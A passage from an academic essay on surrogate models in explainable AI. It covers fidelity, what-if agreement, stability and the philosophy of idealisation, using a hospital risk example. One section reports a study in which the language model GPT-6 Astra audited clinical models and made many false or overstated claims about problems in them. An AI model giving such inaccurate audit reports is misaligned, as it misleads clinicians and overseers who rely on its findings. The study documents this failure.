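where sᵢ and tᵢ are the surrogate's and the target's scores for case i and t̄ is the target's average score. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than giving everyone the average, and negative for one that does worse. Suppose that the target gives four patients risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the surrogate gives them 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. Then R² = 1 − 0.04/0.29 ≈ 0.86. If the hospital calls a risk above 0.65 "high", however, the two models disagree about the third patient. A builder whose users will see labels should therefore report agreement on labels as well as R².

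The builder should test the surrogate on cases it was not trained on, because a surrogate can overfit the target's outputs just as any model can overfit its data. For this reason, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) calculate R² on both training and test data in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*.

### Fidelity and accuracy

When two models give a patient the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so if they agree on 85% of patients, their accuracies differ by at most 15 percentage points. But two models that are both 80% accurate can still disagree on up to 40% of patients.

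A surrogate can also be more accurate than its target in cases where the two disagree. For example, the two-level tree would be more accurate for younger smokers with high cholesterol if few of them fell ill.

When the target model outputs scores, a surrogate can match it closely and still be much less accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. In several tests, the surrogates closely approximated the network's outputs but predicted the true values less well than the network did, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. This can happen when the network's advantage over a linear model comes from a small part of the variation in its outputs. A surrogate that misses only this part still has a high R², but users cannot learn from it why the network predicts better than a simple formula.

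### What-if agreement

Users who want to change a label need to know how changing an input would affect the target's output. The two-level tree does not use smoking, so it implies that a change in smoking would never alter the label. In the network, a change in smoking alters the label for every patient who has exactly one of the other two features, which is 120 + 60 + 140 + 90 = 410 patients. The tree is therefore wrong about the effect of smoking for 41% of patients, the same percentage as a surrogate that labels everyone low risk.

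This error rate is much higher than 15% because the answer depends on two outputs, one before the change and one after it, and is wrong whenever the surrogate gets exactly one of them wrong. The altered cases can also fall into a group that few real patients belong to. The tree mislabels the 60 younger smokers with high cholesterol, but another 120 patients would join that group if they took up smoking, and the tree would then mislabel them too.

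*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes two measures that can help check this match. One is to change an input so that it no longer meets a rule's conditions and see whether the target's output changes. The tree's rule "older and high cholesterol: high risk" covers 190 patients. Setting their cholesterol to normal changes the network's label for 110 of them, while the other 80 stay high risk because they smoke. High cholesterol therefore makes a difference by itself for only 58% of the patients whose label the rule is supposed to explain.

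The other measure compares how often the surrogate and target agree before and after a small change to the inputs. A small difference is supposed to indicate a robust surrogate, but it can mislead a builder who looks only at averages. When every patient's cholesterol changes from high to normal or the reverse, the two-level tree's agreement with the network falls only from 85% to 82%. But the tree mislabels 150 patients before the change and a different 180 after it, so it is wrong about the effect of the change for all 330 smokers. A builder should instead check, for each patient, whether the change alters both models' outputs or neither.

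The changes should be ones that users might ask about. A hospital would learn little from testing what happens when patients get younger.

### Agreement without the same features

A surrogate can match every label the target model gives and still rely on different features if features are correlated in the data. If every smoker at the hospital also had a recorded cough, and nobody else did, a tree could split on "cough" instead of "smoker" and agree with the network on every patient. The tree would then falsely imply that treating a smoker's cough would change the label. Chlenski and colleagues found that language models, similarly, often gave the same answer although different words supported it.

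Mairhöfer and colleagues examined how often this happens with surrogates for random forests. They compared 12 methods in 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 benchmark data sets, 28 with numerical outcomes and 39 with classes. They measured three things:

- **Prediction similarity:** how far the surrogate's outputs differ from the forest's on test cases, as a root mean squared error for numbers and as the share of different labels for classes.
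- **Structural similarity:** how far the surrogate's splits, rule conditions or coefficients involve the same variables as the splits in the forest's trees.
- **Complexity:** the number of splits, conditions or coefficients.

No method was best on all three. For numerical outcomes, SLIM, which fits a small linear model in each leaf of a tree, came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 benchmark data sets. A single linear model beat it on only three. The simulations show more clearly how the measures can conflict:

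| Method | Prediction similarity | Structural similarity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most representative tree (MRT) | Lowest in two of the simulations with numerical outcomes | Highest in every simulation with classes | 25 to 76 with classes, up to 671 with numbers |
| Artificial representative tree (ART) | Usually low with numbers | Good balance with predictions in the simulation where two features interact | 2 to 5 |
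| Node harvest (a weighted set of overlapping rules) | Consistently high with numbers | Best average rank with numbers | Medians of up to 103 |
| Linear model | High where effects were linear | Low in the same simulations | Medians of up to 77 |
| RuleFit | Highest where two features interact | Low in the same simulation | 5 to 9 with classes |

The simulation with two interacting features also shows how a simple surrogate can mislead an examiner. ART and inTrees used only the two features, out of 20, that determined the class, which describes the data accurately. But a random forest considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. If it considers four of the 20, both relevant features are left out about 63% of the time, so many of the forest's splits must use irrelevant features. An examiner checking whether the forest depends on features it should ignore would not find them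 in the surrogate.

Mairhöfer and colleagues' results have several limits. The results are mostly ranks, so a builder can see which method came closest to the forest but not whether it came close enough. The structural measure records which variables a surrogate uses, not how it combines them, so ten methods got a perfect score in a simulation with only two variables. The count of SLIM's splits omits the coefficients in its leaves, which a user would also have to read. Some methods also failed on part of the data. Node harvest, for example, gave results for only 13 of the 28 numerical benchmarks.

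A builder who cannot look inside the target model can find out which features affect its output by changing one feature at a time and counting how often the output changes. In the hospital's network, changing age alters the label for 42% of patients, and changing smoking status or cholesterol alters it for 41% each. A surrogate that omits smoking fails this test, even if its labels closely match the network's.

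### High fidelity with 128 terms

Language models can now write surrogates with very high fidelity using only queries to the target. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models trained on data from the International Stroke Trial. The models used 25 clinical variables to predict whether a patient would die within six months, or whether a patient would be dead or dependent on others at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which adds up learned curves for single features and pairs of features), a set of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network.

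They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted a flaw in each copy. The flaw was a group of patients whose risk the model under-predicted, a risk factor whose effect went in the wrong direction, or an abrupt step in risk. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could choose any inputs but received only the log-odds the audited model returned.

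GPT-6 Astra had to write each surrogate as a sum of simple terms. A term could be a coefficient times a feature, a coefficient times the product of two features, or a "hinge" such as β × max(age − 70, 0), which has an effect only above age 70. On test patients, these surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogate, which Liu and Yang fitted by standard regression. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, or about three percentage points for a patient with a 50% risk. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an R² of 0.941.

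The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, while the analyst's had 42. Tripling the number of terms reduced the share of unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. Liu and Yang say that a clinician could not read such a surrogate at a glance, and that a shorter one would be less faithful.

The extra fidelity is of little use to a clinician or patient. Nobody can hold 128 terms in mind, so a user would need a computer to work out a patient's score, and could then query the target model instead. Such a surrogate is not a toy surrogate in Páez's sense. It is more useful to an auditor, who can search the formula for every term that involves sex, for instance, or to a builder, who can compare shorter surrogates with it. If a surrogate with six terms has an R² of 0.8 and one with 128 terms reaches 0.976, the builder knows how much fidelity the shorter one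 loses.

GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. This is better evidence for the value of queries than of long surrogates, because GPT-6 Astra listed the flaws separately from the formula. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws caught all 24, but they knew which kinds to look for when they wrote it. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the test does not show how well it would find other kinds.

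Many of the other problems it reported were minor or absent. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, such as a slight step in a tree-based model, but in 15% of the 1,089 cases the program could not find the reported problem at all. A reply could therefore contain both a very faithful surrogate and false statements about the same model. Anyone who uses such an audit has to check each statement against the target model, which takes only further queries.

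### Rare groups and shifted data

A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a flaw completely. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for 8% of patients. A surrogate that misses the flaw but otherwise matches the model has a mean squared error of 0.08, so its R² is 1 − 0.08/1.5² ≈ 0.96. In Liu and Yang's study, the analyst's surrogate had only two interaction terms and could represent the planted subgroups only roughly, but its R² never fell below 0.904.

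Builders therefore need to measure fidelity within groups. As Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, when one group dominates the data, a single global model tends to fit that group and represent minorities poorly. The hospital's two-level tree agrees with the network in 85% of cases overall, but that includes all 670 non-smokers and only 180 of the 330 smokers, or 55%.

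Local surrogates, which builders fit around a single case, have a similar problem. In the experiments in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, most of the sampled points were relatively far from the case being explained, and the surrogate matched the target better at those points than near the case. The paper recommends that builders still measure the average match, but also check the match at the case itself and in any regions that matter for how the explanation will be used.

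The test set needs enough cases from rare groups. If one patient in 500 belongs to a group, a test set of 10,000 contains about 20 of them. Even if the surrogate matches the target model on all 20, its true disagreement rate in the group could plausibly be as high as 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 300 cases and no disagreements, the limit falls to 1%. The builder can create the missing cases if they are realistic.

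Fidelity also changes when the mix of cases changes. If all eight of the hospital's groups were equally common, the two-level tree would agree with the network on 75% of patients. In a clinic that saw only the hospital's smokers, it would agree on 55%. The tree and the network are the same in both examples, so a fidelity figure means little unless the builder says which population it applies to.

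New data may also contain kinds of cases that were absent when the builder made the surrogate. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this with small Transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained the networks to predict closing brackets in nested sequences, then compressed the internal vectors that determine which earlier brackets a network attends to. A simplified version that kept only four dimensions of these vectors made almost the same predictions as the original on sequences with familiar structures. On unfamiliar structures, it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right.

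A surrogate can also outperform its target model. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the network's graded attention with attention to a single bracket, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated how well the original handles such sequences.

They also found a gap in a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained networks on Java and compressed one part of the network at a time. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, compressing one particular part reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on other programming languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar data do not always lower agreement.

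Friedman and colleagues simplified the insides of networks, so their figures do not carry over to trees fitted to a model's outputs. But the likely cause applies to trees too. Compression keeps what varies most in the familiar data and may discard a weaker feature that matters in other data. Similarly, a tree-growing algorithm leaves out a feature that rarely changes the label in its sample.

A hospital can check for such problems by running both models on each month's patients and comparing the results. It should also repeat the check whenever the developers retrain the target model.

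### Stability and rival surrogates

Two people using the same method can extract different trees from the same model. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) explain in *Approximation Trees* that a small change in the sample can lead the algorithm to choose a different feature near the root, which then changes the splits below it. They point out that this matters less if the tree replaces the original model, because the tree then determines the decisions. But if the tree is meant to explain the original model, its structure should be reproducible.

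To test this, a builder can extract the surrogate many times from the same target model, drawing a new sample of inputs each time. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, did this 100 times with three-level trees for random forests trained on two breast cancer data sets. They counted two trees as the same if they used the same feature at every split. With 1,000 queried cases per tree, the most common structure appeared in 44% of the runs on one data set and 11% on the other. When they let the algorithm query up to 100,000 cases, these shares rose to 100% and 94%.

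Rule lists were also unstable. On the first data set, the most common list appeared in 21% of the runs with 1,000 cases. With more queries, a different list appeared in 94% of the runs, up from 19%. A builder with a small sample therefore cannot choose a structure just because it is the most common.

The number of queries needed depends on how close the competing surrogates are. To keep the chance that a new sample would reverse the choice between two of them below a chosen level, the builder needs about

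n > 2z²σ² / d²

cases. Here d is the difference between their average errors, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from case to case, and z is 1.645 for a 5% chance. For example, the rule "older with high cholesterol" mislabels 15% of the hospital's patients and the rule "older smoker" mislabels 17%, so d = 0.02. Exactly one of the rules is wrong for 20% of patients, which makes σ² about 0.2. The builder therefore needs about 2,700 cases. With a random sample of 1,000 that showed the same difference, there would be a 16% chance that the next sample favoured the other rule.

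Counting identical structures can exaggerate the instability. On the second data set, many of the competing trees differed in whether they split on the radius, perimeter or area of cell nuclei, which are nearly interchangeable. Herbinger and colleagues instead use the Rand index, the share of all pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves.

But the Rand index can be high even when two surrogates differ in important ways. If the hospital's two rules are written as trees with three leaves each, their Rand index is 0.91, mainly because both put all younger patients in one leaf. Yet the trees give different labels to 200 patients, and one does not use smoking while the other does not use cholesterol. It is safer to report how often repeated surrogates give different labels and which features they use.

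More queries remove only the variation that comes from sampling inputs. If the developers had trained the target on slightly different patients, the target might have been different, and so might its surrogate. Only more training data can reduce that uncertainty.

When two surrogates are nearly tied, more queries ensure that the same one is chosen each time, but they do not remove the near tie. Vidal and Ferry discuss this for models that predict outcomes, where many models can perform almost equally well while relying on different features. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error is within ε of the lowest, and describes an algorithm, TreeFarms, that can list every such tree if the trees are sparse. Some of these trees split the cases in the same way and differ only in form, while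 others give different predictions for particular groups. The same approach would list the surrogates that are nearly as faithful as the best one if the target's labels replaced real outcomes.

For the hospital, a list of rules with two conditions would include these:

| High risk if | Agreement with the network | Feature left out |
|---|---|---|
| Older and high cholesterol | 85% | Smoking |
| Older and smoker | 83% | High cholesterol |
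| Smoker and high cholesterol | 80% | Age |

A user who sees only the first rule will conclude that smoking is irrelevant, and a builder who wanted to hide a feature's role could choose a rule that omits it. Showing all three rules lets the user see that each feature matters and gives them the full set of pair rules that reproduces the network.

### What to report with a surrogate

*φ-Table* (2025) proposes a table for one type of surrogate that shows fidelity alongside the stability of the coefficients when the data are resampled. A fuller report on a tree or a set of rules would include:

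- the version of the target model, the source of the test inputs, and the number of queries used to build the surrogate
- agreement on new cases, with kappa and the agreement reached by a simple baseline, or R² and the average error for scores
- the share of each class that the surrogate identifies correctly
- for each feature that users might ask about, how often the surrogate is right about whether a change would alter the target's output
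- agreement within important groups, including the group with the lowest agreement, and the number of cases tested in each
- agreement on any new population in which people will use the surrogate
- features that affect the target's output but do not appear in the surrogate
- the surrogate's full size, including any coefficients in its leaves
- the results of repeated extraction, and any different surrogates that are almost as faithful
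- the accuracy of both the target and the surrogate, reported separately from fidelity

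## Whether a simplified and partly false model can give understanding of its target

Most surrogates that are small enough to read disagree with their target on some inputs. This is a problem for Páez, who says that a model becomes transparent only to a user who has succeeded in grasping how it works. Success of this kind normally requires truth. The hospital's network takes smoking into account, but a patient who reads the two-level tree, which labels patients high risk if they are older and have high cholesterol, will come to believe that the network ignores smoking. That belief is false, so it can't be knowledge. Either this patient partly understands the network or merely has false beliefs about it.

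### How much has to be true

Philosophers call a mental state factive if its content has to be true. Knowledge is factive, but they disagree about whether understanding is. Kvanvig and Khalifa, whose views Páez summarises, hold that genuine understanding requires a mostly true account. On the moderate version of this view, only peripheral claims may be false. Kvanvig says that idealised models provide understanding only "in an honorific sense". Elgin rejects the requirement. She calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and requires only that they be "true enough", a standard that depends on the context.

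The hospital's four-leaf tree labels patients high risk if they are older and either smoke or have high cholesterol. It is right about all 420 older patients but wrong about the 60 younger smokers with high cholesterol, because it implies that no younger patient can be high risk. Kvanvig would have to decide whether this false claim is central. It is peripheral for an older patient considering giving up smoking, but central for a younger smoker with high cholesterol. Elgin could say that the tree is true enough for the first patient but not for the second. The two views therefore agree about these patients but disagree about where the understanding comes from. Elgin thinks a falsehood can itself contribute to understanding, for example by making a true pattern easier to see.

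In 2019, Páez agreed with Elgin about understanding but still required explanations to be true. Without that requirement, he argued, the phlogiston theory, which attributed burning to a substance that does not exist, would count as a genuine explanation. He thought explanations of opaque models cannot meet the requirement, because nobody has enough access to the models' inner workings and developers introduce randomness into training. He concluded that research should aim at understanding instead.

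The phlogiston problem also arises for understanding. A staff member who believes that the network labels all older patients high risk will be right about 80% of patients. If understanding does not require truth, it is hard to say why this person does not understand the network. Elgin can reply that the belief is not true enough, but then somebody has to set a standard for what counts as true enough, and that standard will refer to what the network does.

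The argument about access is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to claims about how a network computes its outputs. Anyone who can run the hospital's network can establish that it labels every older patient with high cholesterol as high risk. Training may be random, but a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input. A builder can therefore insist on true claims about what the network does, even if nobody can describe how the network does it.

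### Surrogates as idealisations

Scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for instance, assumes that the particles of a gas do not interact. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. Páez considers whether surrogates belong to either of two types of idealisation.

In a Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem that is too hard to calculate, intending to restore the detail when computers or mathematical methods improve. Páez says that surrogates are different, because a surrogate with all the detail restored "would become the very object it is meant to explain". This is too strong, because adding two leaves to the four-leaf tree removes its last error and still leaves a small tree, not a network with thousands of parameters. But he is right that builders have no plan to restore the detail. They keep surrogates small because readers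 have limited time and memory, and faster computers will not change that.

An Aristotelian idealisation strips away whatever is irrelevant to the problem. On Strevens's version, a model may omit or distort only factors that make no difference to what it explains. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes how physicists can check this for the ideal gas law. They can derive a longer equation in which each added term makes the description of the gas more accurate. The extra terms contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature, but they matter at high pressure, where physicists need a different law. Where the ideal gas law holds, the false assumption that molecules do not interact is worth keeping even though physicists could remove it, because it shows that the interactions are unimportant.

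By Strevens's standard, the hospital's six-leaf tree is acceptable because it includes every feature that affects the label and always gives the right label, even though it leaves out the network's layers and parameters. The two-level tree fails because it leaves out smoking. Páez, however, denies that any toy surrogate model is an Aristotelian idealisation, because many surrogates that use different features can be equally good, whereas a factor either makes a difference or does not.

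Fleisher, whose defence Sullivan discusses, does regard some explanation methods as idealisations of this minimal kind. His main example is LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple linear model to the target's outputs for similar inputs. Critics object that a model that works differently from its target, and sometimes gives different outputs, can only rationalise the target's decisions. Fleisher replies that good scientific idealisations also work differently from their targets and are inaccurate in places. Like them, LIME simplifies, indicates which factors make no difference, and focuses on a pattern of interest.

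Sullivan answers that this shows only what such methods are meant to do, not that they succeed. Flagging and focusing can also conflict. Readers can learn something about the target from a missing feature if the builder omitted it to flag that it is irrelevant, but not if the builder omitted it to focus on something else. The two-level tree leaves out smoking only because its builder limited its depth. A patient cannot see that from the tree, so builders should say why features are missing.

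### When an idealisation deceives

Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the assumption had to be dropped.

To distinguish successful idealisations from deceptive ones, Sullivan asks what purpose the explanation serves, whether the method of simplifying suits that purpose, whether the result passes a suitable test, and how users receive it. For the test, she considers three rules based on Strevens's account:

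- **Map:** the surrogate and the target give the same output for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the target's output unchanged.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

The two-level tree fails the map rule because it mislabels 150 patients. It passes the probability version with a threshold of 0.8, since it agrees with the network on 85% of patients, but Sullivan doubts that 0.8 is high enough to show what made the difference. Builders can apply the elimination rule to one decision at a time. For the 190 older patients with high cholesterol and the 400 younger patients with normal cholesterol, the network gives the same label whether or not they smoke. Leaving smoking out of the tree is therefore justified for these 590 patients, but not for the other 410.

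A surrogate can satisfy the map rule on real data but fail the elimination rule. For example, a decision tree that uses a smoker's cough in place of smoking can label every patient correctly and still wrongly treat smoking as irrelevant. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to satisfy both rules, and cites experiments in which researchers got LIME and a similar method to hide the most important feature.

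The purpose of a simplified model determines which distortions are acceptable. An explanation of how a machine learning model works can leave out causal relations in the world, especially if the model leaves them out too. Advice on how to get a different decision has to account for those relations, because people will act on it. Such advice also leaves out factors that nobody can change. If gender was the main reason a model rejected a loan application, a list of useful steps for the applicant could be good advice, but it would be deceptive as an explanation because it would conceal that reason.

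Users also need to know where the distortions are. Sullivan points out that the ideal gas law works well partly because its users usually know enough physics to recognise its limits. But many people affected by a machine learning model know little about such models. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter argue that people who rely on an approximation have to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain.

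The hospital could print "This chart may be wrong about smokers" under the two-level tree. That would cover all 150 patients the tree mislabels, but it would not warn the 260 non-smokers who have one other feature and would become high risk if they started smoking. A better warning would add "and about anyone who starts or stops smoking".

### Whether there is a ground truth

Páez says that many equally good surrogates exist, the Rashomon effect, because "there is no known ground truth to which they must respond". He infers that comparing a surrogate's features and transition function with the target's cannot show that the surrogate represents the target correctly. The surrogate's value must therefore depend on its users and their purposes.

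His evidence does not support this. He quotes Letham and colleagues on the many equally good models that can fit the same data, but they had no target model to query when they built their stroke lists, whereas the builder of a surrogate has one. If one surrogate implies that a patient's smoking matters and another that it does not, the builder can change that feature, run the network again and see which is right.

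Páez adds that some surrogates may replicate spurious correlations in the original model. Although these correlations would be a fault in a stroke predictor, replicating them is a success for a surrogate, because users need to know that the original model relies on them. Páez also assumes here that there is a fact about what the original model contains.

Some differences among surrogates are harmless. The hospital's six-leaf tree, its three pair rules and its checklist look different but give the same label for every input, so all of them are true of the network's behaviour. The rules "older with high cholesterol" and "older smoker", however, conflict, and a builder can list the patients each one mislabels.

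*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a more precise way to separate the choice of purpose from the facts. It treats explanations as surrogates that answer questions about a target, and defines a task by three choices: a distribution of questions μ, a set of permitted surrogates, and a measure of error D. The risk of a surrogate e is

L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(target's answer to q, e's answer to q).

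Once someone has made the three choices, it is an objective matter which permitted surrogate has the lowest risk. Suppose the hospital permits only rules that label patients high risk if they have two named features. The share of wrong answers depends on the questions:

| Questions | Older, high cholesterol | Older, smoker | Smoker, high cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is each patient's label? | 15% | 17% | 20% |
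| What label does each of the eight combinations get? | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Would a change in smoking alter each patient's label? | 41% | 37% | 42% |

The first rule is best for predicting patients' labels, and the second is best for questions about smoking. If the eight combinations count equally, all three rules tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls a task identifiable if it has a single best surrogate, and recommends that researchers report all the tied surrogates otherwise. It also recommends reporting the lowest risk that any permitted surrogate achieves, since a high figure means the permitted set is inadequate. Here the figures are 15%, 25% and 37%. If the hospital also permits the rule "at least two of the three features", all three figures fall to zero.

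Asking fewer questions does not help to identify the right surrogate. The rules "older with high cholesterol" and "at least two of three" are both right for all 670 non-smokers, so only questions about smokers can distinguish them.

Nobody can query a model with hundreds of features, such as the diabetes forest, on every possible input, so a builder may not know where a surrogate goes wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also stresses that different internal mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone cannot show how a network works inside. This would make Páez's claim much more plausible if the claim concerned mechanisms, but it does not show that surrogates have nothing to be right or wrong about. A surrogate should answer the questions that matter for its users' purposes, but the target determines which answers are correct.

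### What the user grasps through the surrogate

Páez also says there is "obviously no isomorphism or structural similarity" between the surrogate and the target, because they may be different types of algorithm and may not use exactly the same features. Yet he says a model becomes transparent when a user grasps its "functional structure" through the surrogate. If the two models shared no structure, it would be hard to see how studying one could reveal the other's.

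The best reply is that Páez is talking about two kinds of structure. The branches of a tree do not correspond to the units of a network, but the outputs can depend on the inputs in the same way in both. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) uses "functional interpretability" for understanding the function that a model computes, and considers the model's inner workings only where they help with this. Páez himself cites Potochnik's view that the similarity between a representation and its object may be functional.

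The London Tube map, which Sullivan uses to introduce idealisation, is a good comparison. It distorts the paths of the tunnels, but passengers can plan journeys with it because it shows the connections between stations correctly. A false connection would lead some of them to plan journeys they couldn't make.

On this reply, it no longer matters that the surrogate and the target are different types of algorithm. It still matters if they use different features, because Páez's definition of functional structure includes the main features. A surrogate has to include the features that affect the target's output, or at least those its users will ask about, and combine them so that changing one has the same effect as in the target. Where it falls short, users must either know about the fault or have no reason to rely on that part. The two-level tree might be good enough for a non-smoker who wants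 to know about age and cholesterol, but not for anyone asking about smoking.

Páez proposes that surrogates are "epistemic tools". Engineers and policymakers often leave known variables out of a model when they can reach the accuracy they want without them. The developer's intention makes a tree a model of this particular network, but Páez concedes that an intention cannot explain how anyone learns from the tree. He explains that by the successful use of the target model, but successful use needs an explanation too. If an older smoker with normal cholesterol follows the six-leaf tree, stops smoking and gets a low-risk label, the plan worked because the tree was right about smoking. Páez leaves room for this explanation, since he says only that a surrogate's value cannot come *only* from its alignment with the target. He even presupposes some alignment when he requires a surrogate to approximate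 its target to a reasonable degree.

Users can still draw true conclusions from a surrogate with errors if they know how to read it. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, discusses Nguyen's theory that a model represents something if facts about the model can be translated into true claims about its target. We can learn as much about Barack Obama from a colour-inverted photograph as from an ordinary one, as long as we know how to convert the colours. Sullivan applies the theory to models of the world, but it also suits surrogates.

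For the two-level tree, the translation could be that "high risk" means the network labels the patient high risk, and "low risk" means the network labels the patient low risk if the patient doesn't smoke. All the tree's mistakes are about smokers whom it labels low risk, so readers who use this translation can draw only true conclusions about patients' current labels, even though the tree is wrong about 15% of patients. But they can't infer the network's label for smokers whom the tree labels low risk.

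### Different kinds of simplicity

Surrogates are false in different ways because they are simple in different ways. Räz compares linear models with small decision trees, both of which people can usually understand. In a linear model, a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a user who has learned how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves in general. A user can't infer how a tree behaves in one region from how it behaves in another, and so has to start with the whole tree and see how it divides up the inputs.

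Suppose a model's risk score rises by one point for each year of age, and smoking raises it further only in older patients. A surrogate tree that splits at age 50 exaggerates the difference between patients aged 49 and 51 and shows no difference between those aged 51 and 80. A linear surrogate can capture the steady effect of age, but it adds the same amount for smoking at every age. A patient who asks how smoking affects the score therefore needs the tree, but the linear model is better for explaining the effect of another year of age.

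Räz also notes that a small tree can be easy to grasp even with many possible inputs, because variables that the tree does not split on "can be ignored". This is right when the tree itself makes the predictions, but when the tree is a surrogate, the target may still depend on those variables. People used to reading decision trees may therefore wrongly conclude that variables missing from a surrogate tree do not affect the target's predictions.

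Räz treats understanding as a matter of degree, which helps explain how an imperfect surrogate can be worth having. But one user's understanding does not make up for another's mistake. Older patients can learn everything they need to know about their labels from the four-leaf tree, and it still misleads the 60 younger smokers with high cholesterol.

### When the target cannot be replaced

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a surrogate completely faithful to the original model would make the original unnecessary, and any other surrogate is wrong somewhere. She also argues that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

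The first half of the dilemma is often good advice. Once the hospital has the six-leaf tree, it can use the tree to label patients and stop using the network. Even an inexact surrogate may be unnecessary if a simple model predicts the real outcomes as well as the complex model does, as the bail checklist did when compared with a random forest. In such cases, the hospital or court should use the simple model and tell people how it works.

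But the person who needs the explanation often cannot replace the target. CK, the customer whose credit assessment led to the European ruling, had no power over the company's scoring method. A patient who received a label last year may still want to know why, even if the hospital has since switched to a decision tree. When the target is a group of judges, a model that predicts their decisions has no authority to make them. For tasks such as recognising images or translating text, many developers think that black boxes are much more accurate than any model a person could read.

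In these last cases the surrogate will usually be wrong somewhere. Sullivan replies that good scientific models also contain falsehoods, so falsehood in itself is not the problem. This answers the claim that an unfaithful explanation is worthless, but it does not help users who cannot tell whether the surrogate is wrong about their case.

Users who already have the target's output can compare it with the surrogate's. The 150 patients whom the two-level tree mislabels would see that its label differs from the network's and know not to rely on it. But the 80 patients with all three features would see the right label and could still wrongly conclude that lowering their cholesterol would change it. To protect them, the hospital has to run the network on the changed inputs before anyone acts on the tree. If the hospital can't do that, Rudin's objection is a good reason not to give patients the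 tree.

### Interpretability without transparency

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, raise a different objection, which applies even to a surrogate that is never wrong. They hold that an explanation is transparent only if the user can readily understand it and its logic is identical to the algorithm's. A separate model built to explain the algorithm therefore provides "interpretability, but not transparency". The six-leaf tree fails this test because it checks a patient's age and then cholesterol, whereas the network does not.

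Part of this dispute is about words. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "explainability" for a user's ability to understand the system's logic, and say that two users may get different explanations from the same representation. Their notion of explainability is closer to what Páez means by transparency, so he could accept that surrogates are not transparent in their sense and still keep his own claim.

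They are right, however, that a surrogate does not show how the target reaches its output. Even if the tree always gives the same label as the network, a nurse who tells a patient "the network checked your age first" is saying something false. The nurse can truthfully say "you are high risk because you have at least two of the three features", since this describes how the label depends on the inputs. Anyone who uses an exact surrogate should claim only how the output depends on the inputs.

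Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree with Páez that people need to understand how trained systems work as a whole, but recommend mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They argue that safety requires an understanding of the whole system, and that the usual strategy in explainable AI, which explains a system in separate pieces, fails to provide it. Their recommendation is more convincing for engineers than for patients. An engineer may have to predict what a network will do with inputs unlike any tried before, and a surrogate's agreement with its target on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the two will agree on such new ones.

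Explanations based on a network's internals can also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Several popular methods for explaining neural networks can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends that researchers run the same analysis on a randomised network and check that their finding is clearly stronger in the trained one.

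### Useful explanations and true ones

Explanations that are true to a model may be useless to the people who receive them. According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which uses fake review detection as its example, explanations based on a model's internals can seem opaque or arbitrary to users. Users find explanations easier to understand and more persuasive when they resemble the ones people give each other, but these may have little to do with what the model did. The paper questions the assumption that an explanation is good insofar as it reflects the model's internal causes, and contrasts this with the view that an explanation's value depends on how people interpret and use it in their own work.

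This second view is more permissive than Páez's. He also judges surrogates by what users can do with them, but he requires users to reason correctly about the target. A story that satisfies patients but leads them to expect the wrong label would fail his test, even if they called it useful.

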